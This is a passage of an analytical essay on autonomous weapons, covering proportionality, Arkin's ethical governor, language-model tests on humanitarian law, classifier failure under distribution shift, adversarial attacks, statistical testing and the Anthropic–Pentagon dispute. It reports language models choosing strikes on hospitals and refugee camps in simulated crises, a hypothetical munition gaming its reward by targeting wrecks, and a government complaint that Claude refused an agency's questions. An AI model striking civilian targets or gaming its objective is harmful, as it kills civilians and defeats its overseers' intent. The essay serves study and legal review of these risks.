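Civilian harm can be roughly measured in deaths, injuries and destroyed homes, though somebody has to decide how to add them together and whether to count patients who die later because a strike cut off a hospital's electricity. Military advantage has no unit. Destroying a bridge may decide a battle on the evening before enemy armour crosses it and achieve almost nothing the next morning. A camera would record the same bridge both times, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, the position of other units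 and guesses about what the enemy will do next.

The word "excessive" does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and officers and legal scholars disagree too widely for engineers to derive a standard from their answers.

A programmer could set a fixed limit on civilian deaths, for instance that a certain kind of command post is worth up to 20. The weapon would apply the limit consistently, and lawyers could object to it before anybody fired, which they cannot do with a judgement that an officer has not yet made. But the limit would leave out the reasons that justified it, so it would still be 20 if the enemy had abandoned the command post, or if friendly troops were going to capture it within the hour anyway. It could also become an allowance, so that an attack expected to kill 19 civilians would be permitted even if waiting until evening would spare nearly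 all of them.

American forces have used casualty figures as a limit above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. This brings more human judgement into the decision, whereas a weapon that acts alone uses the figure in place of that judgement.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a proportionality assessment by giving numerical scores to both military advantage and expected harm. In the simulation, a human operator and an AI agent spend an hour planning to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it, at the risk of cutting civilian fibre-optic connections beyond a legal threshold. At first the team could balance advantage and harm lawfully. Under high uncertainty, however, the score for military advantage fell below zero while expected harm stayed high. The advantage score fell partly because the model tied it to authority within the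 team, which has little to do with how much an army gains by disabling air defences. Anyone who scores military advantage must choose what to base the score on, and that choice can determine whether an attack counts as lawful.

According to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), weighing threats against the risks of countermeasures will usually involve some form of human control, even when the software only advises people.

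### Calling off an attack after launch

People can take most precautions before launch, when they choose the weapon, time and area and decide whether to warn civilians. But the duty to suspend an attack continues while the weapon is in the air.

In an invented example, a munition begins its dive 300 metres from a truck at 60 metres per second, so it will hit in five seconds. After two seconds, a school bus pulls up beside the truck. The munition can call off the attack only if its sensor still covers the road beside the truck, although its view narrows as it gets closer. The software must then recognise the bus and treat it as a reason to stop while the munition can still turn. The munition also needs somewhere safe to go, because its warhead is still live. Unlike an artillery shell, some loitering munitions can break off a dive and climb away.

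No sensor on the munition can detect a ceasefire, or a report that the truck it is targeting now belongs to an aid agency. People have to send that information over a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. A munition could abort whenever it loses the link, but under heavy jamming it would then abort most attacks, and the army may have chosen an autonomous weapon to avoid that.

The wording of the rule also creates a difficulty, because the duty to call off an attack arises only once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful. If no person is watching, and the software has no category for a school bus, it is unclear to whom this could become apparent. Read literally, the rule would be easier to satisfy with a cruder sensor, but an army has a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, so it cannot excuse an attack by choosing not to look. The legal question then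 concerns the people who chose the sensor and decided it was good enough for that road.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put these duties into software is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. In 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office, Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype in a simulation of a drone hunting enemy troops and vehicles.

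The governor sits between the weapons and the software that proposes an attack. Its inputs are the proposed attack, the boundaries of the mission, any outside intelligence and the objects the sensors have detected. Each object has a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty. From these inputs the governor generates statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility".

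The governor compares the statements with two sets of constraints. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and short-term memory holds the rules for the mission. The drone does not fire if its certainty about the target is below a threshold that people set beforehand. The governor vetoes the attack if it would break any prohibition. Even if it would break none, the drone fires only if at least one rule requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.

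An attack that passes these checks goes to a damage estimator. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon, tries the positions from which the drone could release it and rejects any that would break a prohibition. It then looks for the remaining position with the least "carnage", the total of expected casualties and structural damage. The acceptable total depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5. At 1, the governor allows no collateral damage. At 2 it allows a low level, at 3 and 4 a medium level, and at 5 even a high one. If the damage is too great, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

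In one demonstration, the drone found enemy troops attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but possibly not the people in the taxi.

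The governor's logic works as Arkin intended, and it sensibly checks for reasons not to fire before calculating how to fire. But people had already made most of the difficult legal judgements and entered them as inputs. The prototype's designers openly assumed that accurate identification of targets would become possible. The program includes an instruction to have friendly forces take wounded or surrendering enemies prisoner, but neither demonstration tested how the drone would detect a surrender. People set the military necessity score, so the governor did not have to estimate military advantage. The designers also acknowledged that the values in the table used to determine what was "excessive" were hypothetical.

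Even the veto at the cemetery depended on prior knowledge of the mission area. If the same troops had been burying a comrade in an unmarked field, with their families present, no landmark would have triggered the veto. The governor would have needed to identify the families as civilians, estimate how many would die and compare that number with the score for the troops.

It is unclear whether any military has used the design. The science writer Paul Hyman wrote that it was "anyone's guess" whether the Pentagon intended to use it. Arkin told him that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

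### Experiments on machine legal judgement

Few experiments on this question have been published, and the main ones from 2025 and 2026 test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on written scenarios. They provide little direct evidence about how well a munition recognises targets, but are more relevant to decision-support systems and to future weapons that might carry such a model. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, says that militaries have already used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. It adds that AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support.

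The easiest test is whether a model will refuse a plainly illegal request, because the request itself reveals the violation. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models requests that openly violated humanitarian law. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), there were 322 prompts, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98%.

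*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents. The models' average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage and asks what chiefly constrains it. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a commander would have to. Some questions are not about targeting at all, such as one on an official's duty to answer enquiries about a senior officer's financial disclosure.

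Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what models do when nobody asks them about the law. He ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. Based on values Drinkall took from past conflicts, the average expected death toll per strike on a civilian or mixed-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

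These results are alarming, but even LLaMA-3.1 averaged only 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, out of up to 252 choices. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence. No human players faced the same menu, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. Still, the menu clearly labelled the hospital, and a lawful commander should never have deliberately struck it.

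All three studies tested GPT-4o. It refused nearly every illegal request and scored 95.4% on the rules, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of the crises. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule while pursuing another goal.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing legal judgement in tactical planning. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed identifying details and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Some scenarios involved human shields, protected sites or proportionality calculations. They scored each model's compliance as the percentage of legal constraints that its recommendations respected.

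| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open-source models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that mentioned the relevant constraints more often also complied with them more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to recognise that a constraint applied. They also found that letting models reason at length before answering reduced violations.

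The small models matter most for a weapon that has to carry its own computer and work without a communications link. Compressing them to save memory made them worse, and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even the compressed models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, longer than the whole dive in the school-bus example. The best-scoring model in the tests still violated about one legal constraint in twelve, though the tests took place in January and February 2026 and newer models may well do better.

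Three military-law experts turned the rules, including proportionality, into checklists, and three of the nine AI models under test marked the answers against them. A high score shows that a model's recommendation agreed with those experts' checklist, but other experts might have written a stricter or looser one. The scenarios were also given as text, whereas an autonomous weapon would have to work out for itself what was happening on the ground.

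### How machines could still improve compliance

Even without solving all of these problems, a machine might break the law less often than soldiers do. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of military robots in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A computer can check every proposed strike against a list of hospitals, including the fortieth of the night, when a tired officer might skip the check. Thermal cameras work in the dark, and a drone can watch a courtyard for longer than a soldier can safely stand near it.

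Waiting to check again can also improve accuracy in the base-rate example. If the drone takes a second look at the 68 people it flagged, and this check is also right 95% of the time, about 18 fighters and two or three civilians remain flagged. The share of fighters rises from 28% to 88%. This works only if the errors in the two checks are independent. A second picture of a man with a rake, taken by the same camera from the same angle, will probably produce the same error. A different sensor, or an hour of watching him work, might correct it.

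A robot's greatest advantage may be that it doesn't need to defend itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has to guess whether the driver is a bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital, and if he waits to find out he may die. A robot can wait, because if the car explodes the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin's design makes some use of this. When a drone's identification of a target is uncertain, it can manoeuvre to get a better view instead of firing. Waiting helps because the robot can respond to what people do instead of guessing what they intend, and sensors are much better suited to observing actions than to inferring intentions.

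The advantage shrinks when the robot is protecting people, because waiting puts them at risk. A munition that can stay in the air for only 30 minutes also cannot watch a courtyard all day. And much of the benefit comes from better sensors and from keeping soldiers out of danger. A remotely piloted drone can provide both, since its pilot can use the same thermal camera and is not in the car's path.

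An army could also use the governor's checks without letting the machine choose targets. On a piloted drone, the software could block a strike that the pilot had ordered too close to a hospital, but could never order one. The army would lose a target if the software wrongly vetoed a strike, and any unlawful strike the software failed to veto would still be one the pilot had decided to carry out.

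## Why behaviour in combat can differ from behaviour in tests

The arithmetic for the inhabited district depends on the drone's classifier being as accurate there as in testing. But snow, new camouflage or a different model of truck can raise the error rate, and testers won't see that increase if their tests included none of these.

### Reliability, predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the idea that military AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in the conditions where they use it. Understandability is how well they can grasp why it did or will do something. Reliability is how often the system performs its function correctly under stated conditions.

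Reliability measures how often a weapon works as intended, so a commander cannot use it to predict what the weapon will do on a particular occasion. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability from predictability, which it divides into a narrow and a broad sense. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing the process by which the weapon works. In the broad sense, it also means knowing what will result. The ICRC considers every autonomous weapon somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable as well.

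A landmine is easy to understand, because enough weight on the plate sets off the charge. A well-made mine is also reliable and explodes nearly every time. But the soldier who buries it cannot foresee whether an enemy will step on it next week or a child will step on it ten years after the war.

A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. A heat-seeking munition that never finds its target in thick fog will fail on most days of a foggy month, but its crew will know when it will fail. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that failure can be predictable.

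Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should at first act as handlers of opaque AI systems rather than users, much as they would with dogs. A handler can often predict how a particular dog will behave in a crowd without knowing how its brain produces the behaviour. Similarly, an image classifier may recognise 99% of tanks on a test range although nobody knows which features it relies on. It might have learned to recognise the tank's outline, or the tracks the tank leaves in sand. Not knowing which may not matter on the range, but it makes it hard to predict how the classifier will perform elsewhere.

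A weapon's predictability and understandability also depend on who uses it and where. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that nobody can measure either quality once and for all, partly because users differ in how well they understand a system. An engineer who spent a year training a classifier may foresee a mistake that would surprise a lieutenant who took a two-day course.

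### When the battlefield differs from the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it encounters in use. Objects may look different, as when mud covers a vehicle's markings. The mix of objects may change, as when a weapon tested among tanks is sent to a town full of delivery vans. Or the same appearance may indicate something different. A pickup truck with a metal frame on the back might belong to a builder in one war and carry a rocket launcher in another.

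A system's behaviour will reflect any gaps between its training data and real operating conditions, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). Armies have particular trouble closing these gaps because, although they can photograph their own tanks at any time, they cannot photograph an enemy's new vehicle in the smoke of a future battle. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) therefore expects some failures that are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate individually.

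A good test result offers little protection if the cases a classifier gets wrong are rare in the test but common in combat. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a test show snow-covered vehicles, and the classifier gets all of these wrong and the rest right. Its test error rate is 1%. In a winter campaign where 90% of the vehicles are covered in snow, the same classifier would be wrong 90% of the time.

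To put this generally, let *P* be the distribution of situations in the tests and *Q* the distribution in combat, and let *e*(*P*) and *e*(*Q*) be the error rates on each. If no kind of situation is more than *w* times as common in combat as in the tests, then:

*e*(*Q*) ≤ *w* × *e*(*P*)

In the example, snow is 90 times as common in combat as in the tests, so the limit is 90 × 1% = 90%. The inequality is useful only to somebody who knows *w*. If combat includes situations that the tests left out altogether, no finite *w* exists and the inequality sets no limit.

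Suppose instead that a share *a* of combat situations is entirely new and the rest are distributed exactly as in the tests. The error rate in combat can then be as high as *a* + (1 − *a*) × *e*(*P*). If 10% of situations are new and the test error rate is 1%, the combat error rate could reach 10.9%. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate of *e*(*P*) more precise but would not help estimate *a*.

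This is the worst case, and it may not happen. Classifiers often cope with conditions missing from their training data, and one trained on clean trucks may still recognise muddy ones. But usually nobody can prove beforehand that it will. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that modern machine-learning models typically lack a formal theory that guarantees their behaviour.

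An army can respond by using the weapon only where conditions resemble the tests. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to judge the machine's reliability alone, because people decide where to use it. The article also rejects a single reliability figure, because a specialised weapon may perform badly on average but very well in the environment it was designed for. The ICRC also accepts that limits on a weapon's task, area and time make its effects more predictable. Such limits work well for known weaknesses, but an army that has not found the snow problem has no reason to keep the munition at home in winter.

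### How much accuracy classifiers lose

Armies and manufacturers publish very little about how weapons in service perform in changed conditions, so the best public figures come from civilian research. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, trained a model on satellite pictures taken before 2013 to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use, such as airports and hospitals. The model was right about 60% of the time on other pictures from the same years. On pictures from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was about 53% overall and only about 32% in Africa, although in the earlier period it had not been much below 60% on any continent.

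Accuracy therefore fell by seven percentage points on average, but by much more in one region. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods for making models more robust, and none did better than ordinary training. Later entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard, built on much larger pre-trained image models, raised accuracy in the worst region into the high 40s, but still misclassified about half the pictures there.

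These percentages are not estimates for any weapon, because sorting buildings into 62 categories is harder than separating tanks from everything else, and because nobody was trying to fool the model.

### Enemies who study the weapon

An enemy will look for situations in which the weapon fails and create as many of them as it can. The weapon's average error rate in tests is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail in combat.

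*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) examines this problem for autonomous weapons. The title refers to a well-known 2013 experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network then classified the bus as an ostrich. Someone who knows how a classifier responds to each pixel can calculate such changes. An enemy in the field has a harder job, because it has to paint or attach a pattern that works from many angles and often cannot inspect the weapon's software. It may get the chance to do so, however, if it captures a munition that failed to explode.

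The main defence is to train the classifier on deliberately altered pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, three percentage points above the previous best. The best models classify the unaltered photographs correctly almost every time. The test also set a fixed limit on how much an attack could change each pixel, which an enemy would not have to observe.

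Soldiers don't need mathematics to fool a detection system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a trial in which engineers spent six days teaching a system to recognise approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. A human sentry would probably have noticed the box, because the marines under it were giggling. The engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, but the marines would then have tried something else.

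Decoys fool people too, and armies have long used inflatable tanks to deceive pilots. But a decoy meant for people has to look like a tank to them. Something that fools a classifier may look like nothing in particular to a person, so an officer checking the area for tricks could miss it.

### Surprises that better sensors would not prevent

Even if a weapon recognises everything correctly, its designers may have given it the wrong objective. Suppose engineers train a munition in simulation and award a point for every armoured vehicle it hits. It may learn to prefer burnt-out wrecks, which are easy to find and never move. Nobody would notice this on a test range without wrecks. Classifiers can have a similar flaw. If training only minimises the number of mistakes, mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier counts the same as the reverse.

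Wood describes a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles capably and reliably but takes no account of nearby civilians. By the usual measure, it would look better than a system that often holds fire to spare civilians. A reliability figure therefore means little until someone has stated what the weapon is supposed to do, and a weapon that strikes less reliably may be more acceptable.

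Weapons that behave well on their own can also behave badly when they interact. For example, two hostile navies might each operate unmanned patrol boats that have five levels of alert and open fire at level five. Whenever a boat detects stronger radar signals, it moves to a higher level and strengthens its own radar. Each navy has tested its boat against ordinary ships, where it never went above level two. When the two boats meet, each responds to the other's radar until one of them fires, perhaps within seconds. Neither navy could have found the problem in advance without the other's secret software. Spazian and colleagues warn of such feedback loops, both between systems and among the components of a single system. They add that backup measures meant to make a system safer can also make it more complicated.

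Software updates can also make a weapon more accurate overall but worse where mistakes matter most. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them ambulances, the old version misclassifies 40 vehicles, including two ambulances, while the new version misclassifies only 20, but ten of those are ambulances. Anyone who looked only at the total would approve the update. An army could refuse all updates after approving a weapon, but the old software will gradually become less accurate as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

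### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 an argument about reliability became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

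Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He also supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

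The Pentagon replied that it wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes and had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's exception would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was largely about whether a supplier may set such limits. But "human involvement" is broad enough to include a commander sending a loitering munition down the supply road, and that munition is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own directive. The Pentagon's assurance therefore does not rule out the weapons that most of this debate is about.

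Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but in his statement Amodei gives no error rates and does not say how reliable the models would need to be. The company also markets itself as careful, so it has something to gain from saying no. Still, his claim fits the published tests, in which language models that knew the rules of war well sometimes broke them.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the government to bar contractors from using its products. Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a Californian court struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the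 D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

The Washington court relied on a different worry about unpredictability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court also gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates. The Pentagon's fear of refusal and Anthropic's fear that the model would attack when it should not are both about whether people can foresee what it will do. However, the court was ruling on the government's power to exclude a supplier and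 did not decide whether Claude was fit for use in weapons.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request in October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has meanwhile turned to other suppliers. By 1 May it had accepted AI from xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

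### Chatbots and the cameras in drones

Amodei's claim is about general-purpose models, not the much smaller vision systems that today's drones carry. A typical vision system only estimates how likely a picture is to show each of a few kinds of object. It may mistake a tractor for a tank, but it cannot refuse an order or invent a new plan. Engineers can test it on pictures of the places where crews will use it.

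A general-purpose model accepts almost any instruction and can produce almost any text, so its possible failures are much harder to list. Drinkall notes that language models make things up, repeat misinformation and find patterns that do not exist, especially in long exchanges or unfamiliar conditions. He also thinks thorough evaluation can make them more predictable. When such a model controls other software, it may do things nobody asked for.

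A military planner might still want a general-purpose model to coordinate a group of drones or interpret a commander's orders, while a small vision system in each drone finds the targets. The army would then need to test the two together, because the model could send the drones to the wrong road even if the vision system recognises trucks well.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Soldiers also surprise their commanders. They panic, shoot at their own side and sometimes murder prisoners. The officers in the proportionality experiment gave widely different answers about the same attack. If armies can accept such unpredictability from people, a defender of autonomous weapons may ask why machines have to be more predictable.

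Some unpredictability is unavoidable in war and cannot by itself rule out a weapon, but an army has to know roughly which mistakes to expect and how to limit them. Armies have had centuries to learn this about people. An officer knows that a platoon will make more mistakes after two nights without sleep, and can withdraw it from the front line. That experience is a poor guide to machines, which, as the ICRC points out, make mistakes that a human never would. A soldier who doesn't recognise what he sees often knows that he doesn't and can ask, whereas a classifier can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

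Unlike soldiers, copies of a program all have the same flaws, so they can all fail at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1% chance of wrongly shooting someone on a given day. There will be about ten such shootings a day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that 1,000 identical drones share a flaw that appears only under a certain light, which occurs at random on one day in 100, and that the flaw makes every drone wrongly attack someone. The average is still ten a day, but most days have no wrongful attacks and a few have 1,000. A 30-day trial would miss the flaw about three times in four.

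Human errors can also spread. A false intelligence report, for example, may send a whole battalion to the wrong village. And once engineers have found a shared flaw, they can correct it in every drone, whereas no army can cure 1,000 soldiers of panic. The comparison therefore does not favour people in every respect, but it favours them most in unfamiliar situations and large operations, where one undiscovered flaw could do the most damage before anybody noticed.

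Wood's comparison with dogs suggests how people might learn to cope with the remaining unpredictability. Handlers train with a particular animal, learn its habits and give it tasks that suit it. A unit that has flown the same few drones for months could do something similar. A crew would find this much harder with a munition that explodes the first time they use it, especially if its software was updated the night before.

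## How much testing and legal review can assure

Before an army issues a new munition to its crews, engineers test it and lawyers review it. Engineers *verify* a weapon by checking that it meets its specification, and *validate* it by checking that a weapon built to that specification does the job its users have in mind. The loitering munition on the supply road might pass verification because it never leaves the ten kilometres the commander set, yet fail validation because its profile for "armoured vehicle" also matches combine harvesters. Test and evaluation provides the evidence for both. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still changing the design. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to war as a test range allows.

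### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

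A lawyer reviewing a rifle mostly needs to know what the bullet does to a body and whether a soldier can aim it. The soldier decides whom to shoot, and the review does not cover that decision. An autonomous weapon does part of the targeting itself, so the lawyer has to examine that too. The lawyer needs to know what the target profile contains, how often it matches ambulances and buses, what weather and decoys those measurements covered, and what the weapon does when it loses its radio link. The answers come from test reports, so the lawyer has no better grounds for confidence than the testers had.

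The sensible result is often a conditional approval. The lawyer might clear the munition for attacks on armour, for up to two hours, on roads that civilians have left, but refuse to clear it for towns. The commander must still judge whether a particular strike would be proportionate.

A single review suits a rifle, because a rifle approved this year will work the same way in ten years, but software changes much faster. Retraining a classifier on new pictures can change its answer to any picture, including those it used to get right. If a weapon kept learning in the field, the version the lawyer approved would no longer exist after the first mission. Engineers can prevent this by switching off learning before they hand the weapon over, but they will still want to update it whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

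Keeping track of versions helps a little, because it at least lets a reviewer check whether the software on a drone is the software that passed the tests. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Under the same guidance, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

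### The rule of three

Suppose testers give the munition *n* chances to attack the wrong vehicle and it never does. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers could have been lucky. By the statistical "rule of three", if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

The derivation is short. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failure in that trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

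(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A weapon with a failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. The chance that this particular weapon is below that limit also depends on what people knew about the weapon beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

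The table shows how many trials testers need. A single failure raises the number by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

If 95% of the people flagged by the drone in the inhabited district were to be fighters, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to show it about 3,000 civilians without a single wrong match, and trials with fighters would not count towards the total. Even a good weapon could easily fail this test. A drone that wrongly flags one civilian in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of passing.

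The rule uses only trial results, but engineers often know more than that. They understand how a fuse works and can inspect its parts, so they don't need to set off 30,000 fuses. They know much less about why an image classifier gives the answers it does, so they have to rely more on trials.

### How combat breaks the assumptions

The formula multiplies 1 − *p* by itself *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent and *p* stays the same.

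Trials are often less independent than they look. Three thousand video frames of the same three trucks, filmed on one afternoon, are closer to three trials than to 3,000. Identical software makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 drones share a flaw that appears only under a certain light, on one day in 100. Testing all of them for three days produces 3,000 results but samples only three days of light. To rule out a flaw that appears that often, testers would need about 300 days without a failure, however many drones they flew each day.

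The failure rate *p* also changes between the range and the battlefield, because conditions differ from those tested and because an enemy who discovers a rare weakness can make it common. A software update changes *p* too, so strictly the count of trials restarts from zero. An army that updated its software every month would need about 100 independent trials a day to keep showing a rate below 1 in 1,000. Engineers can save work by rerunning old tests, and if they changed only the navigation software, the earlier results for the classifier probably still hold. But if they repeatedly fix whatever failed in the same set of tests, the software becomes fitted to those tests, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

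Combat missions cannot easily make up for too few tests. Testers on a range know which vehicles are tanks, but after a real strike the army may record a burnt-out delivery van as a destroyed troop carrier and so count a failure as a success.

### What simulation adds

Testers can run the munition's software through 30,000 simulated dives, with a school bus pulling up at a different moment in each, and repeat them after every update. No army can afford that many live attacks, and testers can't put real surrendering soldiers in front of an armed drone. In simulation, they can also change one condition at a time, such as the height of the sun, to find out what causes an error.

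A clean record in simulation, however, shows only that the failure rate is low in the simulator. To apply the result to a real road, testers need to know how often the simulator and reality disagree. Suppose they stage 300 scenes both live and in simulation, and the munition behaves the same way in both versions of every scene. By the rule of three, the simulator and reality disagree in fewer than about 1% of scenes of that kind. Any failure on a real road is either one the simulator would also produce or one it would miss. So even if 30,000 clean simulated runs put the simulator's failure rate below 0.01%, the failure rate on real roads could still be roughly 1%, which is no better than the limit from 300 clean live trials alone.

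Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. If a simulated weapon attacks a school bus even once, engineers have reason to look for the cause, although it may lie in the simulator. But people decide what goes into a simulator, and they may leave out a situation nobody has thought of, in which the weapon could fail.

### DoD Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on testing these weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

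Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. After the first operational tests, engineers must test any later change to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. That requirement is sensible, but faster changes also make the weapon's last review go out of date sooner.

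The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a threshold, testers cannot know whether they need 300 trials without a failure or 30,000.

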